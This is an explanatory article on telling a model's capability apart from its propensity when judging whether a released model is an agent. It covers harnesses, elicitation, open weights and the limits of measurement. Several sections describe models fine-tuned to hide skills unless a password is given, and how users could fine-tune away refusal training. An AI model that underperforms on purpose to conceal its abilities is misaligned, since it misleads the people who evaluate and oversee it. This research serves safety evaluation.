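# Capability and propensity in tests of whether a released AI model is an agent

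## What is being claimed when a released model is called "not an agent"?

When a developer or commentator calls a newly released artificial intelligence (AI) model "not an agent", they are describing it as a tool that answers a request and then stops. They may mean that the model cannot carry out a long task by itself, or only that, as released, it does not tend to. The first is a claim about capability, which is what a model can do under the most favourable conditions stated. The second is a claim about propensity, which is how often a model tends to behave in a given way under stated conditions. Researchers test for both properties, which are easy to confuse but differ whenever a model can do something that it seldom does. Evidence about a model's propensity is much easier to gather than evidence about the limits of its capability, and it does not show where those limits lie.

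### How a model becomes an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, a word or part of a word at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in a neural network. OpenAI released the large model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It has about 117 billion weights, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), in which the company describes the model and its tests.

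The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers set these numbers through training. Developers first pre-train a network on an immense body of data, which gives it broad knowledge. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of the output it wants. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, and the training procedure rewards good ones, penalises bad ones and adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

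A prompt is the text a model receives before it responds. It contains the user's request and usually a system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever runs the service, which the user may never see. A prompt changes what the model writes but not its weights.

A released model can write a command but needs a harness to run it. A harness is a program around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and feeds back the results. (The *International AI Safety Report* calls this "scaffolding".) Suppose a user asks for a bug to be fixed in a large piece of software. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) would handle the request in a loop. It sets up the system prompt and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command, then sends the model the conversation so far. If the model asks to open a file, the harness opens it and adds its contents to the conversation. It shortens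 the conversation if it has grown too long, then calls the model again. The model may next ask to run a test, then to change a line of code. After thirty rounds the bug may be fixed, although the model has only produced text.

The loop ends when the model first replies with a final answer instead of a tool request. A model that tends to reply immediately with advice on fixing the bug would therefore end the loop in the first round, even if the harness offered every tool it needed. An observer could not tell it apart from a model that was unable to fix the bug.

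Researchers define "agent" and "harness" in slightly different ways. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires a harness to have four elements: the loop, an interface to tools, management of what text the model receives, and controls such as limits and verification. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single question and answer as the limiting case of an agent, one that calls its model once and takes no action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) locates agency in the coupling of a model with its surroundings. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adopts the equation "Agent = Model + Harness", so "a raw model is not an agent". By that definition, no released set of weights is an agent, and calling a particular model "not an agent" gives no information about it. An informative claim has to be about what the model does, or could do, in a harness. People who call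 a model an agent in this sense mean that, with tools and little human direction, it pursues a task over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions as it goes.

### Where the distinction comes from

Evaluators take the present form of the distinction largely from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at several AI companies, universities and policy institutes. They asked developers to assess how capable a model is of causing extreme harm and, separately, how strong its propensity to do so is. They also proposed a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. The rule deliberately ignores any tendency the model has to behave well.

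Shevlane and colleagues applied the same split to agency. They wrote that whether a model can pursue goals effectively is a question about its capabilities. They treated it as a question about propensities whether the model is more goal-directed than its developer intended, and whether it resists a user who tries to build it into an autonomous system with harmful goals.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, makes a similar division. It lists operating autonomously, planning over long horizons and using tools as capabilities, and "goal-pursuing" as a propensity. Another list covers "affordances", the circumstances in which a model runs, including its access to tools and the level of human oversight. A working agent combines items from all of these lists, so someone who says a model is not an agent could be denying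 an item on any of them.

Short definitions of "agent" hide the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI "which can make plans to achieve goals" and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. The word "can" makes this a definition by capability, so a model that could do all of this but never does would still qualify. The same model might not qualify under the *International AI Safety Report*, which describes agents as systems that developers design to pursue goals.

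Capability and propensity also affect test scores in different ways, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematically. Designers of examinations often model the chance of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply success rises around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. Too little or too much of a propensity such as risk aversion can lower it, so the paper gives each task a lower limit L and an upper limit U. It makes success proportional to σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ)), where θ is now the strength of the propensity, and the product is high only between the limits. Across six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted results better than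 either did alone. The experiments covered propensities such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, but not the tendency to act, which plausibly affects success in the same way. For example, a model asked to fix a bug fails if it stops after opening one file, and may break the program again if it keeps rewriting files after the repair.

A change in a score therefore needs interpreting. *Evaluated Properties*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, gives the example of truthfulness, which depends on both knowing the facts and reporting them honestly. A model that becomes more truthful may simply know more. Similarly, a model that finishes more long tasks than its predecessor may be more skilled or just slower to give up.

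### Four claims

A person who calls a released model "not an agent" may be making any of these claims:

1. The model does not act unless someone tells it to.
2. The model declines to act when someone asks it to.
3. The model cannot act as an agent even with the best prompt and tools.
4. Nobody can train the model into an agent for less than some budget B.

Claims 1 and 2 are about propensity. Claim 1 is that the model answers an ordinary question and then waits, rather than going on to do things nobody requested. An excellent software agent could satisfy it, because Claim 1 doesn't cover what a model does when a user tells it to act, for example by typing "fix this bug and keep going until the tests pass." Claim 2 covers that case. It would be true of a model that responds to such a request with advice, or with a plan for the user to carry out. Since both claims describe tendencies, each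 needs a rate and a set of conditions before anyone can check it. A model that declines such requests 95 times in 100 will act for a user who asks often enough.

Claims 3 and 4 are about capability. Claim 3 covers every prompt and every harness, so one combination that works would refute it. Claim 4 extends the denial to further training, and it means little until the speaker specifies B, the data, computing and expertise that somebody might use for fine-tuning. If B has no limit, the claim is almost certainly false, because a rich enough developer could use the old weights as the starting point for what amounts to a new model. A useful B can also be small. The *International AI Safety Report* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated with a stronger model.

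If nobody can train a model into an agent for less than B, then the model cannot be one without training either, so Claim 4 implies Claim 3. The claims about propensity do not support the claims about capability. A model may decline every request to act and still have a latent skill, meaning one that a different prompt or a little training would bring out. The reverse inference also fails, because a model with no competence as an agent may still run commands unasked as soon as someone mentions a bug, and make a mess.

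### Default, best and trained scores

Comparing these claims requires a scored task. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model 500 real software issues to fix in code repositories, and automated tests check whether each fix works. Let S(w, p, h) be the average share of issues that a model with weights w resolves with prompt p and harness h, and let w₀ be the released weights.

- D is the score under default prompting: S(w₀, p₀, h₀). The prompt p₀ is an ordinary request with no instruction to persist or act independently, and h₀ is whatever harness comes with the release.
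- E is the highest value of S(w₀, p, h) over every prompt and every harness.
- F(B) is the highest value of S(w, p, h) over every prompt, every harness, and all weights that somebody can reach from w₀ by training at a cost of at most B.

It follows that D ≤ E ≤ F(B). E cannot be lower than D because the default prompt and harness are among the combinations that E ranges over. F(B) cannot be lower than E because a person with a budget of B can spend nothing and keep the released weights. With no budget, keeping those weights is the only option, so F(0) = E. F(B) never falls as the budget grows, because a person can always spend less than the full budget. If a score of at least τ counts as being an agent, Claim 3 means E < τ and Claim 4 means F(B) < τ. Claims 1 and 2 cannot be written this way, because a low D can come from a tendency to stop early, a lack of skill, or both.

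Prompts alone can change these scores a lot. A phrase in the system prompt sets the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b to low, medium or high, and in OpenAI's tests the model scored 47.9%, 52.6% and 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified at those settings. The smaller gpt-oss-20b did best at medium effort on Tau-Bench Airline, a test of tool use, scoring 32.0%, 42.6% and 38.0%, so a tester who wants to know E has to search for the best setting. The tester also has to search across harnesses. *SkVM* (2026) notes that some offer a rich set of tools and can start several sub-agents at once, while others can do little more than read files, write them and run commands.

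No tester can try everything. The measured value of E is the best score among the combinations tried, and the measured value of F(B) is the best score among the training runs carried out, so both may be too low. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to write out its reasoning could significantly improve its performance. Until then, GPT-3's E was higher than anyone had measured. The measured F(B) can even be lower than the measured E, because a clumsy fine-tuning run may damage a model and leave it with a lower score than good prompting gave it. The tester then learns something about that run but very little about F(B).

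A test meant to give a lower bound on a model's capability can still overestimate it by accident. The best score from many noisy runs is partly due to luck, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that some models have trained on questions later used to test them. A tester can reduce both errors by rerunning the best-scoring setup on new tasks.

*Evaluated Properties* describes tests of dangerous capabilities as giving upper bounds on risk, while Casper and colleagues hold that the worst behaviour a test finds is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible case. Both positions are defensible. A model cannot do more than its capability allows, whatever its habits, so the true E or F(B) is a ceiling on what users could get out of it. The measured value is a ceiling only if no later user tries harder than the tester did. The European Commission's chapter addresses this condition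 by requiring state-of-the-art elicitation (efforts to bring out the best performance a model can give), through means such as fine-tuning, prompt engineering and changes to the harness. Developers who sign must at least match the elicitation skill of the people who might misuse the model.

### Why open weights matter

That condition is hardest to meet when a developer releases a model with open weights, which anyone can download, run and train further. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can add a system prompt, decide whether to offer fine-tuning, watch for misuse and withdraw access, although users still write their own requests and many connect the model to their own harnesses. After an open release, the user chooses the prompt, the harness and any further training. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that open weights cannot be recalled and that their safeguards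 are easier to remove. OpenAI said it tested gpt-oss differently from its other models because determined attackers could fine-tune it, and the company could not add protections or revoke access afterwards.

Claims 1 and 2 then describe only the model as its developer releases it. A user who wants a less passive model can rewrite the system prompt or fine-tune the model, and how well this works depends on E and F(B). Users are also likely to get more out of the same weights over time, because harnesses will improve and fine-tuning is getting cheaper, so a fixed budget buys more of it. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model might one day use later models as tools.

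A developer can try to estimate F(B) before releasing the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using reinforcement learning with a web browser for biology and a coding environment for cybersecurity. OpenAI evaluated the default model separately. The budget B for the fine-tuned versions was large, because the researchers had a leading laboratory's training software, which few of the people who later downloaded the weights could match.

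## When does a model have a skill that it does not show?

When fine-tuning raises a model's score, it may have brought out a skill the released weights already had, or taught the model something new. To tell these apart, we need an account of what it means to have a skill without using it. Linguists have had one since 1965, when Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says on a particular occasion. By this distinction, a speaker who garbles a sentence while tired still knows the grammar.

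The philosophers Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to machine learning in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They describe a man named Kevin who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He may do badly in a dim room without having lost that skill. Similarly, a language model may do badly on a test because of the prompt, the tools or other settings, and still have the skill being tested.

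### Succeeding when it tries

A natural first definition is that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners assume this, but they object that it counts coincidences as capabilities. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The reply is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. They therefore propose that a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task whenever it "tries" to do it. A model tries to add, with no will or effort implied, if adding is the best explanation of its output, meaning the one that best predicts what the output would be if the question changed.

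A tester can check whether a model is trying to add by changing the question in two ways. Replacing 23 with 24 changes the sum, so a model that is adding should give a different answer. Rewording the question doesn't change the sum, so the answer should stay the same. A model that is obeying the order to output 57 fails the first check because it still answers 57. A model that adds badly can pass both checks, in which case it counts as having tried and failed.

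The tester puts many questions to the model under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and calculates the success rate among the rest. If t is the share of questions that the model attempts, which measures propensity, and c is the share of attempts that succeed, which is evidence about capability, then the model's default score D is t × c. A model that attempts 5% of bug repairs and completes 80% of those scores 4%. A model that attempts every repair and completes 4% gets the same score, although the first model is a competent repairer that rarely tries. A high c is weak evidence of capability if t is tiny, because the model may be attempting only the easy cases. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any model that attempts only a narrow range of questions.

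Prompts can change either number. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt raise t by showing the model which task to attempt, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning raises c. They think that training on human preferences, which developers use to discourage harmful answers, mostly lowers t for those answers and leaves c unchanged.

The test is easier to apply to addition than to bug fixing, because a bug has many acceptable repairs and a model may write a different one on each run. A tester would have to compare what the repairs do instead of looking for identical text. Harding and Sharadin designed their test for standalone language models, and they leave open what the right test would be for larger systems that contain one.

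Their condition also limits what should count towards E, the best score with any prompt and harness. If a prompt contained the finished repair, almost any model could output it, but copying would explain that output better than repairing would. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues make a similar distinction for translation in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They accept a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator but rule out one that includes a French–English dictionary.

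Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so fine-tuning produces a different model, whose abilities may not be those of the original. E therefore describes one model, while F(B), the best score after training within a budget of B, covers many. Fine-tuning can still provide evidence about the original. If a model learns to succeed with very little computing compared with its first training, they take that as an indirect sign that it already had the ability, and they suggest using the amount of computing to measure how hard the ability was to elicit. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, make the same division in a checklist on which evaluators should record whether the model is a fine-tuned variant and, separately, the settings, tools and limits of the test.

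The account has trouble with a model that can never try. If refusal training were so effective that no prompt ever got the model to attempt hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say that it has the ability. Philosophers met a related problem with people, such as a dancer who dances well except when she sets out to dance, because she then becomes too nervous. Harding and Sharadin point to a revised account, in which someone is able to do a thing if some action is practically available to them and trying that action would typically result in their doing the thing. For a language model, they measure availability by the probability that the model writes text that carries out the action. A model that always refuses then lacks the ability, because no action that would produce hate speech is available to it. Its E would be low, but its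 F(B) might be high, since a user with the weights could try to undo the refusal training.

### Tools that a system could get for itself

Harding and Sharadin hold the model fixed and vary its surroundings. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, also considers how a system might change its own surroundings. Its paper *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, calls the tools and opportunities open to a system its affordances. A system's contextual capabilities are what it can do now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain by using those it has. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web could find a calculator, so adding them is a reachable capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given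 any affordances at all.

A model whose harness offers few tools may still be able to act as an agent by using a command line and an internet connection to install the others it needs. A tester who cuts the connection measures only what the system can do with the tools provided.

In Apollo's framework, "reachable" capabilities do not include those reachable only by training, because fine-tuning changes a system's absolute capabilities. A new system prompt also changes them, because the framework counts prompts as part of the system. If a better prompt doubles a score, Sharkey and colleagues would say the system's capabilities have changed, while Harding and Sharadin would say the same model is working under better conditions. Both descriptions fit the measurements, but a claim that a model "cannot" do something is hard to assess without knowing whether the speaker counts the prompt as part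 of the model.

### Three reasons for failure

A model that fails at a long task may have a suppressed skill, meaning that it would succeed if it tried but seldom tries. It may have every component of the skill but fail to combine them. Or the skill may be absent, because the model lacks at least one component.

Designers of school tests have long separated some of these cases. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for basing AI evaluations on a theory of capability, describes a statistical model in which each question requires certain skills, such as addition and subtraction for 3 + 4 − 1. A student with the skills answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip, and a student without them answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess. Suppression looks like a very large s. But the test designers give each question the same s for every student,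 whereas a language model's chance of slipping also depends on its prompt and training.

If the skill is suppressed, a few examples should raise the score sharply, and more should add little. The model should also improve on parts of the task that the examples did not cover. Reinforcement learning should also raise the score, provided that the model sometimes succeeds, because the training needs successful attempts to reward.

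A model can be good at each step of a task and still usually fail the whole task, because errors accumulate. Suppose a bug repair takes thirty steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, it completes 0.9³⁰ of repairs, or about 4%. At 99% a step, it completes about 74%. Training on single steps should therefore raise the score on whole repairs, even if the training includes no whole repair. A tester can also look for this kind of failure without training the model. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, compares a model's unaided score on a task with its score when the tester supplies correct results for the preceding steps. If the model does well only with that help, the problem is in the earlier steps or in carrying their results forward.

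If a model lacks one component of a skill, help with the other steps will not let it complete the task. A small amount of training should mostly teach it to repeat the examples, and reinforcement learning should stall because no attempt earns a reward. The score should rise only as the model gets enough material to learn the missing component.

### Models trained to hide a skill

To check these expectations, researchers need a model that they know has a particular skill. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by deliberately hiding skills, fine-tuning a strong model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. For coding, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to answer like one with 1 billion. They then tried to recover the strong performance through further training, without using the password.

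On tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model so little to learn from. Examples from one subject usually unlocked others too, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. Examples from a subject that they had never locked were not very effective.

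Training on answers from Llama-7B, another fairly weak model, worked less well. The locked model became better than Llama-7B but stayed well short of its own hidden level, however many examples it received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions Anthropic could draw from testing Claude 3 for dangerous skills by training it on examples from an earlier Claude.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the skill in coding and in criticising code. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why a lack of correct solutions stops learning in one common method. The method samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer by how far its reward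 is from the group's average. If every answer fails, all the rewards and their average are 0, so the problem provides no training signal. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all the attempts in a group of eight about 92% of the time.

In the mathematics case, the model had the skill by construction, but reinforcement learning failed to bring it out. A tester who knew only about that failure might have concluded that the model could not do mathematics. Restoring a skill with a few examples is good evidence that the model had it, but when training fails, the examples or the method may be at fault.

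Real hidden skills may be harder to recover than those in the locked models, which followed a simple rule about a password, had just received extra training in the skill they were hiding, and had no defences against further training. The tasks also required only single answers, without tools. In a toy experiment with small networks, Greenblatt and colleagues found that a skill locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as one locked afterwards. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, still listed as an open question whether training a model on examples reliably corrects for tests that underestimate its abilities.

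### Does reinforcement learning add skills or sharpen them?

Outside such experiments, nobody knows in advance which skills a model has. Researchers have instead asked whether a trained model can solve anything that the original model could not solve in many attempts. They measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt will solve it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1%, the probability of at least one success in 256 attempts is about 92%.

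Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning in which a program checked each answer. They tested several families of models on mathematics, coding and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 percentage points higher than the trained version with 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the one-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the 256-attempt score fell.

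An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the original model solves each problem on 5% of attempts, and training changes those rates to 90% and 0%. The average score on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only one.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the originals' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, the original had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. On a competition test, the original could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. They concluded that the training made the model more likely to use reasoning it already had and did not add fundamentally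 new patterns.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reply in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that a model which fails a problem in exhaustive sampling does not have the skill to solve it. They invented four algebraic systems so that the models could not have memorised the answers, and trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 single-step problems. They then tested the models on 800 problems that needed two to five steps. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable afterwards, defined as success on at least one attempt in eight. The average success rate on those problems was 60%. Some Llama and Gemma models also got worse at steps they had already mastered.

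Their explanation is that the model has the component skills but does not reliably combine them. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. Raising the success rate on each step to 70% raises the rate for the whole problem to about 17%. Wang and colleagues accept that the training may add no new knowledge, but count reliably combining the steps as a new capability.

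Much of the dispute is over how often a model must succeed to count as having a skill. If a model solves a problem 0.24% of the time, it has about a 73% chance of failing all of 128 attempts, and about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. Wang and colleagues would usually class the problem as beyond the model, while Yue and colleagues, with enough sampling, would class it as within the model's reach. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success, which favours Wang and colleagues here, and point out that a program choosing words at random would eventually produce any answer.

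A low success rate is useful to a user only if something can pick out the correct attempt. If good automated tests exist for a bug, a harness can generate 256 repairs and keep one that passes, so a success rate of 1% becomes a usable skill and counts towards E. Testers therefore have a reason to keep sampling the original model after training it, because the trained model can score higher on a single attempt but lose rare solutions that the original could find.

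The studies also differ in substance. Wang and colleagues' trained models beat the originals at every number of attempts, perhaps because their invented problems left more room for improvement than familiar mathematics did. Neither group trained agents. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of repeated interaction with an environment may be one reason the training they studied added so little, so their result may not carry over to the agentic training discussed later.

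### Was a taught skill there all along?

Yue and colleagues did find one kind of training that expanded what a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model learned from long worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The trained model beat the original version however many attempts each was given, so the training did more than help it make better use of solutions the original could already find.

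Cai and colleagues used far fewer examples. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, showed it a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, the 256-attempt score rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The original models had failed 538 test problems in every attempt, and the trained models could solve 226 of these. The total number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the models must also have lost the ability to solve 38 others. Because the method also chose its training problems differently, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the stronger model's solutions.

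It is harder to tell whether those 226 solutions were latent. Sixty worked examples are too few to teach mathematics from scratch, so the models must already have had most of what they needed. But they may have lacked a particular method that the examples taught them, in which case the skill was absent before training. The case for calling a skill latent is weaker when the examples are longer, more numerous or written by a more capable author, and stronger when the model also improves on problems that need methods the examples never showed. No specific number of examples separates latent skills from taught ones, so a claim that a skill was latent should state the training that brought it out.

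A developer deciding whether to release open weights usually does not need to know whether training uncovers a skill or creates one. What a user can do with the weights depends on F(B), which is the same in both cases. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss before release, it did not need to know which had happened to learn what the trained model could do. The distinction matters more for a hosted model that users cannot train, because the right prompt might release a suppressed skill, while a missing skill would have to come from the prompt or the tools.

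How to describe a released model also depends on how much training it needs to become a competent agent. If a handful of examples is enough, "it does not act on its own" may be accurate, but "it cannot act on its own" is probably false. If the model has to be trained on thousands of a stronger model's solutions, "cannot" may be true of the released weights, though it leaves out how easily someone could change them.

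## How much of a model's passivity comes from its prompt and tools?

Changing a model's prompt or harness costs far less than training it, so anyone who finds a released model passive would normally try that first. The model's default score is D = t × c, where t is the share of tasks it attempts and c is the share of its attempts that succeed. Whether the change helps depends on which of these is low.

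Suppose two models each repair 6% of a set of bugs. The idle model attempts only 10% of the bugs and repairs 60% of those, while the weak model attempts them all. Adding "keep working until the tests pass" to the prompt could raise the idle model's score to 60%. It would barely help the weak model, which needs more skill, usually from further training.

The figure of 60% assumes that the idle model is as good at the bugs it skipped as at those it attempted. If its success rate on the skipped bugs is c′, a prompt that makes it attempt everything gives a score of tc + (1 − t)c′, which here is 0.06 + 0.9c′. This is 60% if c′ is 60%, but only 15% if c′ is 10%, as it might be if the model had chosen the easiest bugs. The tester can't work out c′ from the default test, because the model didn't attempt those bugs, and has to add the sentence and run the test again.

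Data in *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) show how much t can matter. The researchers, at Microsoft, gave eight model configurations the same 206 office tasks, such as sorting messages into folders or scheduling a meeting, and the same 46 tools. They counted separately the failures in which a model never called a tool. The results below, for four of the models, are calculated from their counts, treating a run as an attempt if the model passed or called at least one tool.

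| Model | Passes | Failures with tool calls | Failures without | Attempted (t) | Success per attempt (c) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69 | 130 | 7 | 96.6% | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 88 | 71 | 65.5% | 34.8% | 22.8% |
| o3 | 46 | 136 | 24 | 88.3% | 25.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 43 | 92 | 71 | 65.5% | 31.9% | 20.9% |

GPT-5.2 and o3 have almost the same score, but GPT-5.2 attempted fewer tasks and succeeded at a larger share of those it attempted. GPT-5.2 also succeeded as often per attempt as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so on this measure the 10.7-point gap between their scores comes entirely from tasks on which GPT-5.2 did nothing.

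Singh and colleagues warn that a missing tool call does not show why the model didn't make one. It may have refused, guessed, or correctly reported that it lacked the right tool. They flagged 54 tasks that needed a tool the harness did not supply or that concerned a user other than the one in the test mailbox. GPT-5.2 failed 71 tasks without calling a tool, so even if these included all 54 flagged tasks, at least 17 failures need another explanation. Each model ran only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

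A model can also start a task and stop too soon. In *BABA-Bench (2026)*, a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, 1,053 runs were incomplete, and 71% of these ended because the model declared itself finished while required work remained. Only 3% of the early finishes contained no action. The main cause was that the models had not found a route to the solution, though stopping early looks like passivity. Two of the models could usually carry out a safe plan when given one. Telling such a model to keep going helps only if more searching would turn up the route.

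*OWE-Bench (2026)*, a set of long engineering tasks with no pass mark at which to stop, found that Claude models stopped after a fixed share of the time limit they were told, while GPT models worked right up to it. The models' ranking changed with the limit. A low score under a generous limit may therefore reflect a habit of stopping early as well as a lack of skill.

### Instructions to keep going

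*Using GPT-4.1*, OpenAI's developer guide to its April 2025 model, recommends putting three reminders in the prompt of any agent. The first tells the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the user's request. The second tells it to read files with its tools instead of guessing what they contain. The third, which is optional, tells it to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result. OpenAI wrote that the three together raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified "by close to 20%" and turned the model from a "chatbot-like state" into a much more "eager" agent.

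OpenAI did not say whether the 20% gain meant 20 percentage points or a rise of one fifth. Its best score for GPT-4.1 on this test was 55%, with a longer prompt that included the same instructions. If that was the score after the improvement, the model started at about 35% if the gain was 20 points, or about 46% if it was one fifth. Either gain is probably too large to be chance variation. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which scores from ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2 to 6 points. OpenAI also reported gains of 4% from explicit planning and 2% from passing tools to the model in its preferred format, which are small enough to be noise.

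The guide gives no separate figure for the instruction to persist, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to a higher t. A model that reads a file instead of guessing its contents will probably write better repairs, which raises c. But OpenAI's description of a chatbot becoming an eager agent suggests that much of the change was in how readily the model acted.

OpenAI had emphasised examples of agentic problem-solving in GPT-4.1's training, yet the model still needed the reminders. One possible reason is that OpenAI also trained it to follow instructions more literally than earlier models, which had inferred more about what users wanted. A literal model may answer a question about a bug without fixing it, because nobody asked for a repair. Someone who tried GPT-4.1 with ordinary requests could have accurately reported that it tended to hand control back early, but would have been wrong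 to infer that it could do no better, since a few sentences in the prompt raised its score.

The habit has persisted in much more capable models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1* warns that the model might end long tasks before reaching a complete solution, but says OpenAI found this behaviour "promptable". Its suggested prompt tells the model to be "extremely biased for action" and, if a user asks whether to make a change and the answer is yes, to make it.

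OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its current models, warns developers that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. To remove this habit, OpenAI supplies a prompt for cases where the model is about to end its turn with a plan, a suggestion or a routine question. The prompt tells the model to take the next steps itself if it is authorised, but to stop before irreversible or destructive actions. OpenAI does not report how often either model stops early, so its guides show that the habit exists and that prompts can change it, but not by how much.

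Prompts can make a model more passive as well. OpenAI advised developers using GPT-5 for coding to control the model's "eagerness", for example by limiting the number of tool calls. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the Claude models, notes that Claude may only suggest changes to code when a user asks for suggestions, but will edit the code when told to change it. Anthropic offers developers one prompt paragraph that makes Claude act by default and another that makes it wait for a clear instruction. Whether the same weights look like a tool or an agent therefore depends partly on which paragraph the developer chose.

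The same prompt can affect models differently. Anthropic warns that instructions written to get earlier models to use their tools enough may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overuse them, and advises developers to tone down such instructions. So a tester who finds that one prompt has no effect on a model has learned little about whether a different prompt would.

Some harnesses already include instructions to persist. *Unfinished-Bench (2026)* tested models with and without such instructions, and had to remove several from its harness's default system prompt for the condition without them. One began "Keep going: Work autonomously until the task is fully resolved." Most models received two blocks of these instructions by default, while OpenAI's gpt-oss received an extra block telling it not to stop after writing a plan or a single command. A score from the unmodified harness is therefore not D,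 which excludes such instructions, and may be lower than E, the best score with any prompt and harness.

### The same model in different harnesses

A harness can also directly control whether a model can stop. *PaperBench (2025)* asked models to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch and scored the results against detailed checklists. In the basic harness, a model had up to 12 hours but could stop at any time. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, claiming that they had completed the work or met a problem they could not solve.

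The researchers then removed the option to finish early and changed the prompts to encourage work in small steps. OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, and its smaller o3-mini rose from 2.6% to 8.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had led in the first setup, fell from 21.0% to 16.1% and trailed o1. The researchers suspected that the new prompts happened to suit OpenAI's models, and thought Claude might have beaten o1 if they had removed the option to stop without changing the prompts. Because they changed both at once, the experiment does not show how much of o1's gain came from each.

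When the researchers extended o1's time limit to 36 hours, its score reached only 26.0%. On a subset of four papers, it made most of its progress in the first hour, and people with doctoral training in machine learning overtook it after 24 hours. Stopping early had hidden part of what o1 could do, but once it could no longer do so, its lack of skill at long tasks limited its score.

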